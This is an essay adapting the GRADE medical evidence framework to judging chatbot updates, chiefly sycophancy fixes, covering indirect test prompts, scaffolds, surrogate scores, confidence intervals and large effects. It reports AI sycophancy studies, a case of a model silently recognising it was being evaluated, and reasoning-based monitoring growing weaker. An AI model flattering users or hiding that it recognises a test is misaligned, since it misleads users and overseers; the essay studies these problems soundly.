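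Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to improve results on public safety tests for ten failings, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve results on several tests at once, which may have favored methods that carry over. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for misbehavior in real use, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

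The effect of training therefore carries over to new prompts in some cases and not in others. Doctors can reasonably expect similar effects in different patients because human bodies work in much the same way. Developers don't yet have a comparable reason to expect similar effects on different prompts, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods generalize better than others. A panel should therefore reverse Core GRADE's default and expect to take off a level when the test prompts differ from users' messages, particularly if the test prompts resemble the training data, unless the developer has shown the same effect on prompts of a very different kind. A model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test may also give no sign of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni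 et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

This stricter rule is fair because a developer can often fix the problem with little work. Guyatt and colleagues point out that if trials include both young and old patients, reviewers can check whether the effect differs between them. If all the patients were young, reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar diseases, which is less secure. A developer can add thousands of prompts to a finished test much more easily than a drug company can add thousands of elderly patients to a finished trial. For example, a developer that has tested a less sycophantic model only in English has indirect evidence about users who write in Hindi. It can get direct evidence about the model's replies by running the old and new versions on Hindi messages and using graders who know what flattery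 sounds like in Hindi.

### Testing the product that users will have

Developers often test a bare model that receives a question and returns an answer. But many products put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, splits its task into steps or has a second copy check its work. In GRADE's terms, developers who test the bare model are testing a slightly different intervention from the one these products use.

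*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change models' results on safety tests. The study gave six models, in the versions available in February 2026, the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four tests, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, and the analysis included 60,112 scored replies. The ReAct scaffold let the model work in steps with simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's draft. The map-reduce scaffold had the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

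| Setup | Safe replies, all tests combined | Difference from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras had decided before the study to treat results less than 2 points apart as equivalent, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met this standard. The 95% confidence interval for the loss under map-reduce ran from 6.4 to 8.1 points. Some of this loss may come from the test format. Three of the four tests used multiple-choice questions, and when map-reduce split a question into parts, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to answer the parts without seeing them.

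The sycophancy results suggest that these averages don't justify ignoring a missing scaffold, because an average can hide large effects on individual models. Map-reduce changed the average score on the sycophancy test by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4.

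Gringras compared different models rather than two versions of one model, so the study does not directly show that a scaffold would change the effect of an update. The scaffolds were also simple and built for the experiment. But if the same scaffold can make one model more sycophantic and another less so, a developer has little basis to assume it will affect the old and new versions equally. The developer should test both versions with the tools, system prompt and scaffold that users will have. If it has results only for the bare model, or for an earlier version of the update, a panel could reasonably rate the evidence down one level.

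Outsiders also may not know what the intervention was. Guyatt and colleagues mention cardiac rehabilitation programs, which researchers described so poorly in print that hospitals provided something substantially different from what had worked in the trials. A company that reports a reduction in sycophancy without publishing the system prompt leaves other developers in a similar position.

Some users will also avoid the new version, for example by switching to another model. Whether this makes the evidence indirect depends on the decision being made. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some people to have a screening colonoscopy. The invitation reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never went. The researchers estimated a 45% reduction for Norwegians who did go. A patient deciding whether to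 go needs the 45% figure, while a government deciding whether to offer screening needs the 18% figure. A developer changing the default for everyone is in the government's position, so an A/B test that counts all the users assigned to each version gives it direct evidence, even if some of them switched to another model.

### Flattering comparisons

Drug companies have often made new treatments look good by choosing a weak comparison. Guyatt and colleagues cite eight trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with an older one, haloperidol, at 20 mg a day, which is well above the recommended dose. The trials therefore exaggerated how much better patients tolerated the new drugs. In seven of 49 trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers began enrolling patients in the control group after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment worked better. Industry was the main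 funder of all seven.

A chatbot developer could produce the same kind of result by comparing its update with a model it retired last year, or with the current model without its system prompt. If the only results use a baseline older than the version now in use, a panel should usually rate the evidence down one level, because some of the apparent improvement may have come from earlier updates.

Sometimes a change should be compared with another possible fix as well as with the current version. Adding two sentences to the system prompt might reduce sycophancy as much as retraining the model, at far lower cost and with less risk of side effects. Reviewers of burosumab, a drug for an inherited disorder that weakens the bones, wanted to compare it with conventional treatment but found only a trial against placebo. They took the benefit over placebo as the largest benefit the drug could have over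 conventional treatment, and rated the evidence down one level. Likewise, if retraining prevents 20 sycophantic replies per 1,000 compared with the current version, it probably prevents no more than 20 compared with a good new system prompt, and may prevent none. Here too the developer can do better than the medical reviewers, since it can write the prompt and test it.

### Scores that stand in for people's welfare

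Core GRADE calls for the most caution with surrogate outcomes because treatments that improve them have often had disappointing results when researchers measured what patients care about. Under Core GRADE, reviewers name the important outcome and then infer the effect on it from the surrogate. For example, one review compared two procedures for widening a narrowed heart valve. None of the trials had recorded whether symptoms returned years later, which is what patients want to know, but six trials with 458 patients had measured the size of the valve's opening after 30 months. The reviewers therefore labeled their outcome "heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area". They rated the evidence very low because the surrogate was indirect, the trials disagreed and the estimate was imprecise.

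Reviewers rate down less when they are more confident that a change in the surrogate will change the real outcome. Kidney failure disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate, which can eventually lead to fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would rate down two levels if a trial measured only calcium and phosphate, but might rate down one if it measured bone density, which may predict fractures better.

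The illustrative reductions below apply the same reasoning to a chatbot whose developer wants to know whether users will make better decisions.

| What the developer measured | Reduction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings | Two levels | People may approve of a reply that misleads them |
| Return visits | Two levels | People may return because they benefit or because they have become dependent |
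| Score on a multiple-choice sycophancy test | Two levels | Few users talk to a chatbot this way, and the score does not include their reaction |
| Share of realistic conversations in which the model endorses a bad plan | One level | Some users will ignore the endorsement |
| Users' own judgments just after a conversation | One level | They may change their minds before they act |

A same-prompt comparison that starts at high certainty could therefore provide at most moderate certainty about users' decisions if it used realistic conversations, and at most low certainty if it used multiple-choice questions.

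More data will not turn return visits into a better measure. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set out the general problem, which in this case comes down to one equation:

share of users who return and benefit = share who return × share of returning users who benefit

A company's usage logs measure what share of users return, but not what share of those users benefit. If 70% return, the logs are consistent with nine in ten of them benefiting or only four in ten. Recording another million users would make the 70% more precise without reducing the uncertainty about benefit. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer needs a different kind of measurement, such as asking users later what they did with the advice.

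### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A sycophancy score may also be a poor measure of sycophancy. A test has construct validity if it measures the property people take it to measure. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose software accurately predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer reads a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence, but people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so even predictions that are always right could fail to measure diligence.

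Gringras nearly made a mistake of this kind. The study's original plan included 500 questions meant to test sycophancy, but Gringras later realized that they tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). The study kept them as a test of factual recall and added a separate set for sycophancy, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model chooses an answer from a list. The new set covers only a small part of sycophancy, since a model that resists a user's political views could still praise every business plan it sees.

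Question format also matters. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. The gap was reversed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the models scored 85.4% with answer options and 76.2% without them. Differences in scoring may explain part of these gaps, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open-ended ones.

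GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best on open-ended ones. A change in question format would not affect a comparison between two versions of a model if it shifted both scores equally. But since it can reverse the order of two models, it might also reverse the order of two versions. A developer whose users write in their own words should therefore give little weight to multiple-choice results.

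Using several tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, measures can agree because they share a bias. Three sycophancy tests that all measure how a model reacts to a stated opinion could agree closely and still fail to detect a model that flatters people about their work. More convincing evidence would come from having people read a sample of real conversations and checking whether the test score predicts what they find.

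### Trials that measured what happened to people

A few randomized studies have measured effects on people instead of just assessing replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

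The study by Cheng and colleagues is strong evidence against using approval as a surrogate for good judgment, because approval rose as people became less willing to make amends. A live experiment that recorded only ratings and return visits, much like OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, would have favored the sycophantic chatbot. However, the study measured people's intentions soon after the conversation and did not follow up to see whether they apologized. It would therefore be rated down one level for indirectness as evidence about what happens to relationships.

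In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised analysis, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this result is observational, and loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

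These outcomes are much closer to what matters than a test score, but neither study compared an old version of a product with its update. A developer could make that comparison by adding a few of the same survey questions to a longer A/B test, which would give it direct evidence about its own decision.

Until then, it can combine indirect evidence from different sources. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of artificial heart valves for patients on dialysis. Patients with mechanical valves need long-term treatment to prevent blood clots, while those with valves made from animal tissue don't. Studies of dialysis patients provided only very low certainty about bleeding, so the reviewers turned to five randomized trials of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, in other patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. Even after rating down for indirectness, the reviewers had moderate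 certainty that mechanical valves would lead to more bleeding.

Similarly, a developer might show in a same-prompt comparison that its update makes replies less sycophantic, and cite Cheng and colleagues to argue that less sycophantic replies improve people's judgment. But if the update removes only opening compliments, it may not change whether the model takes the user's side in a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues' experiment would then have little bearing on the update.

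### How long evidence lasts

Evidence can also become indirect as products change. The FDA approved the first continuous glucose monitors, which track the blood sugar of people with diabetes, in the late 1990s. People can now wear a sensor for weeks or months rather than a few days, and some monitors connect to an insulin pump. Guideline writers have had to either exclude studies of obsolete monitors or include them at a lower rating.

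Language models change much faster. Gringras published results in October 2026 for models from February, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. By December, Lindsey was writing about GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. Methods for checking models can also become outdated. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a check that relies on reading that reasoning may catch less than it used to.

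Evidence from an earlier version can still be useful after a new one is released. As with any other mismatch, the panel has to judge whether the change is likely to alter the effect. A World Health Organization panel made this judgment when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus escaped antibodies that had worked in earlier trials. For a chatbot, the judgment depends on what the evidence is about.

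Evidence about a model's replies gains or loses value with every release, and even a new system prompt may make it outdated. The developer can replace it by running the same tests again. Evidence about a training method should last somewhat longer. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods will work as models become more capable.

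Evidence about how people react to flattery probably stays applicable longest, because people change more slowly than chatbots. Someone who hears that they were right in a quarrel will probably react in 2027 much as they would have in 2025, whichever model tells them so. This could change if users learn to discount a chatbot's praise, so a developer should occasionally repeat studies of these reactions, but it need not do so for every update as long as it keeps checking how sycophantic its current model is.

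## Rating down for imprecision and inconsistency

A developer that tests the right product on the right prompts can still get a misleading result by chance, because another sample of prompts would have given somewhat different numbers. GRADE calls this imprecision. A developer that runs several tests may also get inconsistent results.

### Comparing the interval with a threshold

As in the pneumonia example, reviewers rate the evidence down one level if the 95% confidence interval crosses the threshold they chose, which is either no effect or the minimal important difference. If the best estimate falls short of the minimal important difference, they assess how certain they are that the effect is unimportant. They usually rate down two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

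Guyatt and colleagues illustrate rating down two levels with a review of corticosteroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. A reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. That interval extends past a threshold of 10 per 1,000 in both directions, so the reduced dose could prevent many deaths or cause many. Reviewers therefore rate the evidence as low certainty and write that the reduced dose "may" lower mortality. If they are unsure whether to rate down one level or two, they can ask whether "likely" or "may" describes the evidence more accurately.

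The same rule applies when a developer wants to show that an update did no harm. Suppose the old and new versions each give a needlessly cold reply to 14 of 700 prompts. The estimated change is zero, but the interval runs from a decrease of 1.5 percentage points to an increase of 1.5. If a change of 1 point would matter, the panel should rate down two levels and write only that the update may make little or no difference to coldness.

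### A worked example with a rare harmful reply

Suppose the rate of harmful replies falls from 0.5% with the old version to 0.3% with the new one, and the panel considers a change of 0.1 points important. If each version answers its own random sample of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

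| Prompts per version | Harmful replies (old, new) | 95% interval for the change | Rating for imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10, 6 | −0.59 to +0.19 points | Down two levels |
| 50,000 | 250, 150 | −0.28 to −0.12 points | Not down |

The developer could truthfully announce a 40% reduction after either test, but the smaller test's result is compatible with both an important improvement and an important deterioration.

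Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes a test more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each prompt, which removes the variation that the two versions share. Suppose that in the smaller test, four of the new version's six failures were on prompts that the old version had also failed. The interval then narrows to between −0.48 and +0.08 points and no longer includes an important deterioration, so the panel would rate down one level instead of two. The versions' results differ on only eight prompts, so the formula is rough and the panel should confirm the result with an exact method.

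Core GRADE adds a check for effects that look implausibly large, because later studies often fail to reproduce them. The check applies to relative reductions above 40%, and possibly above 30%, when the confidence interval does not cross the threshold. Reviewers calculate the optimal information size, which is the sample a single trial would need to detect a modest reduction, typically of 20% or 25%. The usual calculation allows a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. If the studies' combined sample is smaller than this, reviewers rate down.

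The reduction from 0.5% to 0.3% is large enough that a cautious panel would run this check. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 44,000 prompts per version, and a 20% reduction about 70,000. The test with 50,000 prompts is therefore large enough to detect a 25% reduction but not a 20% one. The stricter 20% standard suits this panel, since 20% of 0.5% is the 0.1 points it considers important. The developer could meet that standard by running another 20,000 prompts.

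Large effects are less surprising in model training than in medicine, as Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas showed. But a developer that trains many candidates and keeps the one with the best score should still be suspicious of a large effect, because that score is probably partly luck.

### Prompts that share a template

The intervals above assume independent prompts, but developers often write a few templates and fill in different names, jobs or topics. A model that praises a reckless plan to quit a job and open a bakery will probably praise the same plan for a bookshop, so the second prompt adds little information.

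The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all the results in a group are the same. For groups of *m* prompts:

effective number of prompts = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 2,000 prompts in 100 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so the test provides about as much information as 300 independent prompts. If the 50,000 prompts in the larger test had the same structure, they would provide as much as about 7,500. The interval would then run from −0.40 points to just above zero, and the panel would rate the evidence down one level after all.

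The correlation between results on problems from the same source varies greatly from test to test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on school mathematics problems made from the same template, and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. The score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

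A developer can estimate the correlation from earlier tests. In Qiu's programming data, results from ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much a typical new system's score would vary when its tasks came from fewer repositories, provided there were at least two. Estimating the correlation from the new test alone is much less reliable if that test has only a few groups.

Translations of the same question are also related prompts. Miller analyzed a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Grouping each question's translations made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 prompts gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

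Some groupings can exaggerate the uncertainty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions of a general knowledge test by subject, which changed the conclusion about some pairs of closely ranked models. But Qiu found that on another mathematics test, ordinary intervals worked well once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. A developer should therefore correct for templates, because it could easily have written different ones, but it has less reason to correct for topics if the test always covers the same ones.

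### Current guidance on error bars

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now advise reporting standard errors or intervals, running each test item several times, and working out in advance how many items are needed (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Their guidance excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include most tests of sycophancy, but the statistical advice applies to those tests just as well.

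Evaluators also have to decide which accuracy the interval should describe. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because the test contains only a sample of those questions, and two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A panel needs the interval for all similar questions because users will not send a chatbot the developer's test prompts.

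If an AI model grades the replies, an ordinary interval also leaves out the grader's systematic mistakes. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw scores from AI graders, and shows how a grader in "substantial agreement" with people can produce a convincing but false result. The remedy is to have people grade some of the replies too, use their grades to estimate the AI grader's bias, and correct the result for it. Even a small bias matters when harm is rare. If the grader missed one more harmful reply per 1,000 replies from the new version than from the old, that would explain half of the apparent fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

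### When a test finds no failures

Some harms are so rare that a test may not produce a single case. If each conversation has the same independent probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of *n* conversations without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 independent conversations without a harmful one, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A developer that wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000 such conversations. If its 3,000 prompts came from 150 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template, they would be only as informative as about 450 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 1 in 150.

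Suppose neither version fails in 3,000 conversations, and the panel would care about a change of 1 in 10,000. Either version could still be worse than the other by several times that amount, so the panel should rate down two levels. The developer could use harder prompts that provoke more failures, but these would be less like users' messages, and the panel might have to rate down for indirectness instead.

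### Studies that disagree

Reviewers judge inconsistency mostly by looking at a chart of the studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that they check how far apart the estimates are, how much the intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. For yes-or-no outcomes, reviewers compare relative effects because absolute effects vary with the baseline risk.

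One review covered 13 trials of painkillers injected around the knee during knee replacement surgery. On average, the injections reduced pain by 14 mm on a 100 mm scale, but the trials' estimates ranged from 0 to 36 mm. Twelve of the 13 favored the injections, so reviewers who ask only whether the injections reduce pain would not rate down for inconsistency. Reviewers who ask whether the reduction reaches a minimal important difference of 10 mm would rate down one level, because five estimates fall below 10 mm and eight reach or exceed it. Guyatt and colleagues say that rating down two levels for inconsistency is hardly ever justified.

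Many reviews also report I², the percentage of the variation between studies that comes from real differences instead of chance. It was 95% for the knee trials, whichever threshold the reviewers chose. I² can be misleadingly high when each study is very precise, which will often be true of AI tests because testers can afford to run many prompts. Two tests with 100,000 prompts each might show reductions in sycophancy of 30% and 33% and still have a high I², although the difference would hardly affect a decision.

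Reviewers do not rate down for inconsistency when there is only one study. A developer that ran a single sycophancy test could therefore receive a higher grade than one that ran three and got conflicting results, even though the second developer knows more. A panel can reduce this unfairness by asking for at least two tests, written by different people, before it rates the evidence for any important claim as high.

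If the studies disagree, reviewers look for an explanation. An effect may differ between subgroups, such as older and younger patients, but reviewers who search through enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. Guyatt and colleagues therefore want reviewers to name no more than about three possible explanations beforehand and predict the direction of each difference. A statistical test should show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and comparisons within one study are more convincing than comparisons between studies.

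Trials of beta blockers for heart failure illustrate these criteria. The risk of death fell by a further 18% for every five beats per minute that the drugs slowed the heart. The researchers had planned this analysis and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.006), but they had tested 12 explanations and were comparing separate trials. Guyatt and colleagues rate the claim as moderately credible, which is enough for reviewers to report and grade subgroups separately.

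### Reruns, rephrasings and languages

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. As *evalci* (2026) notes, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. This variation is random error, so it belongs under imprecision. The developer can reduce it by averaging several replies to each prompt. In an example from Miller, two replies per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies reduces it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

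*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks formed 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. When the researchers required correct answers to all four prompts, four times each, the same models succeeded on an average of 86% of families.

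If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their failures were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six recorded tries, and the other half came from prompts it sometimes got right. The researchers chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions of the same kind.

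Inconsistency in GRADE means that the effect of an update differs between studies, so an unreliable model is not necessarily a case of it. A panel should treat reliability as a separate outcome. For example, the developer could count the families of prompts in which each version never endorses a bad plan. This would matter to someone who asks a chatbot about the same plan every evening for a month. Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points when Kelly and colleagues required all 16 answers to be correct.

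Languages are a better candidate for a subgroup analysis. Suppose a developer predicts that its update will work less well in Hindi because most of the training examples were in English. It tests both versions on 2,500 prompts in each language, and counts how often they endorse a bad plan:

| Language | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 250 (10.0%) | 150 (6.0%) | −5.5 to −2.5 points |
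| Hindi | 250 (10.0%) | 240 (9.6%) | −2.0 to +1.2 points |

Chance would produce such a large gap between the two relative effects less than once in 1,000 tests. The developer also predicted the direction of the difference and compared the languages within one study, so the panel should grade them separately. If a change of 1 point matters, the English result shows an important improvement. The Hindi estimate is too small to be important, but its interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the panel should rate the Hindi evidence down two levels. An average over both languages would have hidden this uncertainty from Hindi speakers.

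Guyatt and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a subgroup effect. A panel can be less skeptical about chatbots, for the same reason that it should worry more about differences in population, but it still needs the effect to have been predicted in advance. A developer that tested 40 languages without a prediction would expect about two to stand out by chance at the usual 5% level.

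### Who should choose the minimal important difference?

The choice of threshold can reverse a conclusion. In the test with 50,000 independent prompts, harmful replies fell by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.28. The table shows how the rating for imprecision would change with the threshold, leaving aside the optimal information size.

| Smallest change that matters | Conclusion |
|---|---|
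| 0.1 points | High certainty of an important improvement |
| 0.15 points | Moderate certainty of an important improvement |
| 0.3 points | High certainty that the improvement is unimportant |

The team that built the update should therefore not choose the threshold, and nobody should choose it after seeing the results. Guyatt and colleagues say the choice should reflect the values of patients or another target population, such as the general public. For a chatbot, that population would include users and other people its advice affects, such as the partner of someone who asks about a quarrel.

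The benefits and side effects of a fix both grow with the number of users, so a large user base does not make every difference important. If an update prevents one harmful reply per 1,000 and makes 20 others needlessly cold, the trade is equally good or bad whether the product has 500 users or 500 million. A survey could ask people how many cold replies they would accept to prevent one harmful one, and the panel could base its threshold on their answers. A large user base is a better reason to spend more on testing, because a test costs the same however many people use the product.

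This argument assumes that the same people experience the harm and the side effects. If harmful replies mostly reach users in distress, while everyone else notices only that the chatbot has become less friendly, the majority could outvote those most at risk in a survey of all users. In that case, the panel should set a separate threshold for users in distress, based on their own views and those of people who care for them.

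Stricter thresholds require far more prompts. Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% takes about 70,000 prompts per version, but detecting a fall to 0.49% takes about 7.7 million. A panel that considers such a small change important will usually have to decide before it has precise evidence, and then look for the effect in live conversations after the release.

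## Rating up for large effects and dose-response

Developers looking for an effect in live conversations after a release usually have to compare the weeks before the release with the weeks after, and such evidence starts at low certainty. Under Core GRADE, reviewers can raise that rating if the effect is large or grows with the dose. This matters mainly for monitoring data and incident reports, because same-prompt comparisons and randomized tests already start at high certainty.

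### How large an effect has to be

Guyatt and colleagues set two thresholds for non-randomized studies:

| Relative risk | What reviewers may consider |
|---|---|
| Above 2 or below 0.5 | Rating up one level |
| Above 5 or below 0.2 | Rating up two levels |

The studies must be sound enough to have kept their low rating, and the whole confidence interval must lie beyond the threshold. In a review of observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for babies who slept on their back, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval lies above 2 but part of it lies below 5, so the evidence rises one level, to moderate.

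The thresholds rest on the idea that few hidden differences between groups are strong enough to produce such a large effect. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but some people have a trait that multiplies their risk by *k*. If a share *a* of the treated group and a smaller share *b* of the untreated group have the trait, a study will find a false relative risk of:

false relative risk = [1 + a(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + b(k − 1)]

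If 60% of one group and 20% of the other have the trait, and it triples the risk, the false relative risk is 1.6. If the trait multiplies the risk by ten, the false relative risk is 2.3. It is always smaller than both *k*, the trait's effect on risk, and *a*/*b*, the ratio of the trait's frequencies in the two groups. A single trait can therefore produce a false relative risk above 5 only if it raises the risk more than fivefold and is more than five times as common in one group. Guyatt and colleagues cite modeling studies that found such strong confounding very unlikely.

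A large drop in a chatbot's failure rate may come from a change in the mix of conversations rather than in the model, because a model can fail far more often in some kinds of conversation than in others. If one kind goes wrong 100 times as often as the rest, and its share of conversations drops from 10% to 4%, the overall failure rate falls by more than half even though the model has not changed. Before rating up monitoring data, a panel should therefore ask the developer to compare failure rates within each kind of conversation, which the developer can usually do from its logs.

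A large effect makes confounding a less likely explanation, but it doesn't fix other problems with the evidence. Suppose sycophantic replies fall from 12% to 2%, a relative risk of 0.17. If both figures come from prompts that resemble the training data, the evidence is still indirect, because the developer doesn't know what will happen with users' messages. GRADE also discourages reviewers from rating up evidence they have already rated down.

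The relative risk also depends on what the developer counts. The same update raises the share of acceptable replies from 88% to 98%, a relative risk of only 1.11. The panel should decide in advance to count failures, since failures harm users.

### The parachute argument

Some treatments work so obviously that a trial seems absurd. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) reported searching for randomized trials of parachutes and finding none, and suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine take part in such a trial.

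Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, extended the joke by running the trial. They randomly gave 23 people a parachute or an empty backpack. According to ENTtoday, a medical newspaper, the participants jumped from stationary aircraft at an average height of 0.6 meters. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

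A chatbot developer could make this mistake. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group would include about seven such people per group. It would probably show no difference in how they fared, even if the new version helped them much more.

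But people who say that a treatment is like a parachute are often wrong. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* identified 21 medical practices for which authors had made this comparison between 2016 and 2020. Researchers had already tested 14 of them in randomized trials, which refuted the claim in seven cases, supported it in five and gave mixed results in two. The most effective practice improved its outcome by only 44 percentage points.

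In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) proposed a more objective test, which compares the rate of improvement with and without treatment. They treat the effect as the signal and the condition's usual course as the noise.

| Treatment | Without treatment | With treatment | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother blows into her child's mouth to dislodge a bead from the nose | Stuck for two hours | Out within ten seconds | 1,440 |
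| Laser treatment of a port-wine birthmark | No change for ten years | Better after three months | 80 |
| Surgery for acid reflux | 95% have abnormal test results | 5% have abnormal test results | About 20 |

Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect without a randomized trial if the rate ratio is above 10 and such a difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They still wanted more than one successful case of a trick for removing a bead from a child's nose, because people tend to report their successes. The one series they found recorded success in 15 of 19 children.

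Glasziou and colleagues set a much stricter threshold than Core GRADE does. They point out that the observational studies that misled doctors about hormone therapy had found relative risks of around 2 or 0.5, which is where Core GRADE starts to allow rating up. The two rules have different purposes, since rating up one level brings evidence only to moderate, while Glasziou and colleagues wanted to know when doctors could do without a trial. Still, a panel should be reluctant to rate up for a relative risk only just above 2.

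### Very large effects tend to shrink

In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) examined 85,002 comparisons from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical studies. In 9.7% of them, the first published trial found a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. These trials were small, with a median of 18 events such as deaths or recoveries.

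When reviewers combined these trials with others on the same question, 90% of the very large effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Of the very large effects that first appeared in a later trial, 98% became smaller, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The only treatment in the collection with a large and well-supported effect on deaths was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with severe breathing failure.

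Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, found 44 cases in which a large trial had later tested a very large effect. The effect was weaker in 43 of the large trials, and 19 of them did not find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. However, where the first result had a p-value below 0.001, 19 of 21 large trials confirmed the direction.

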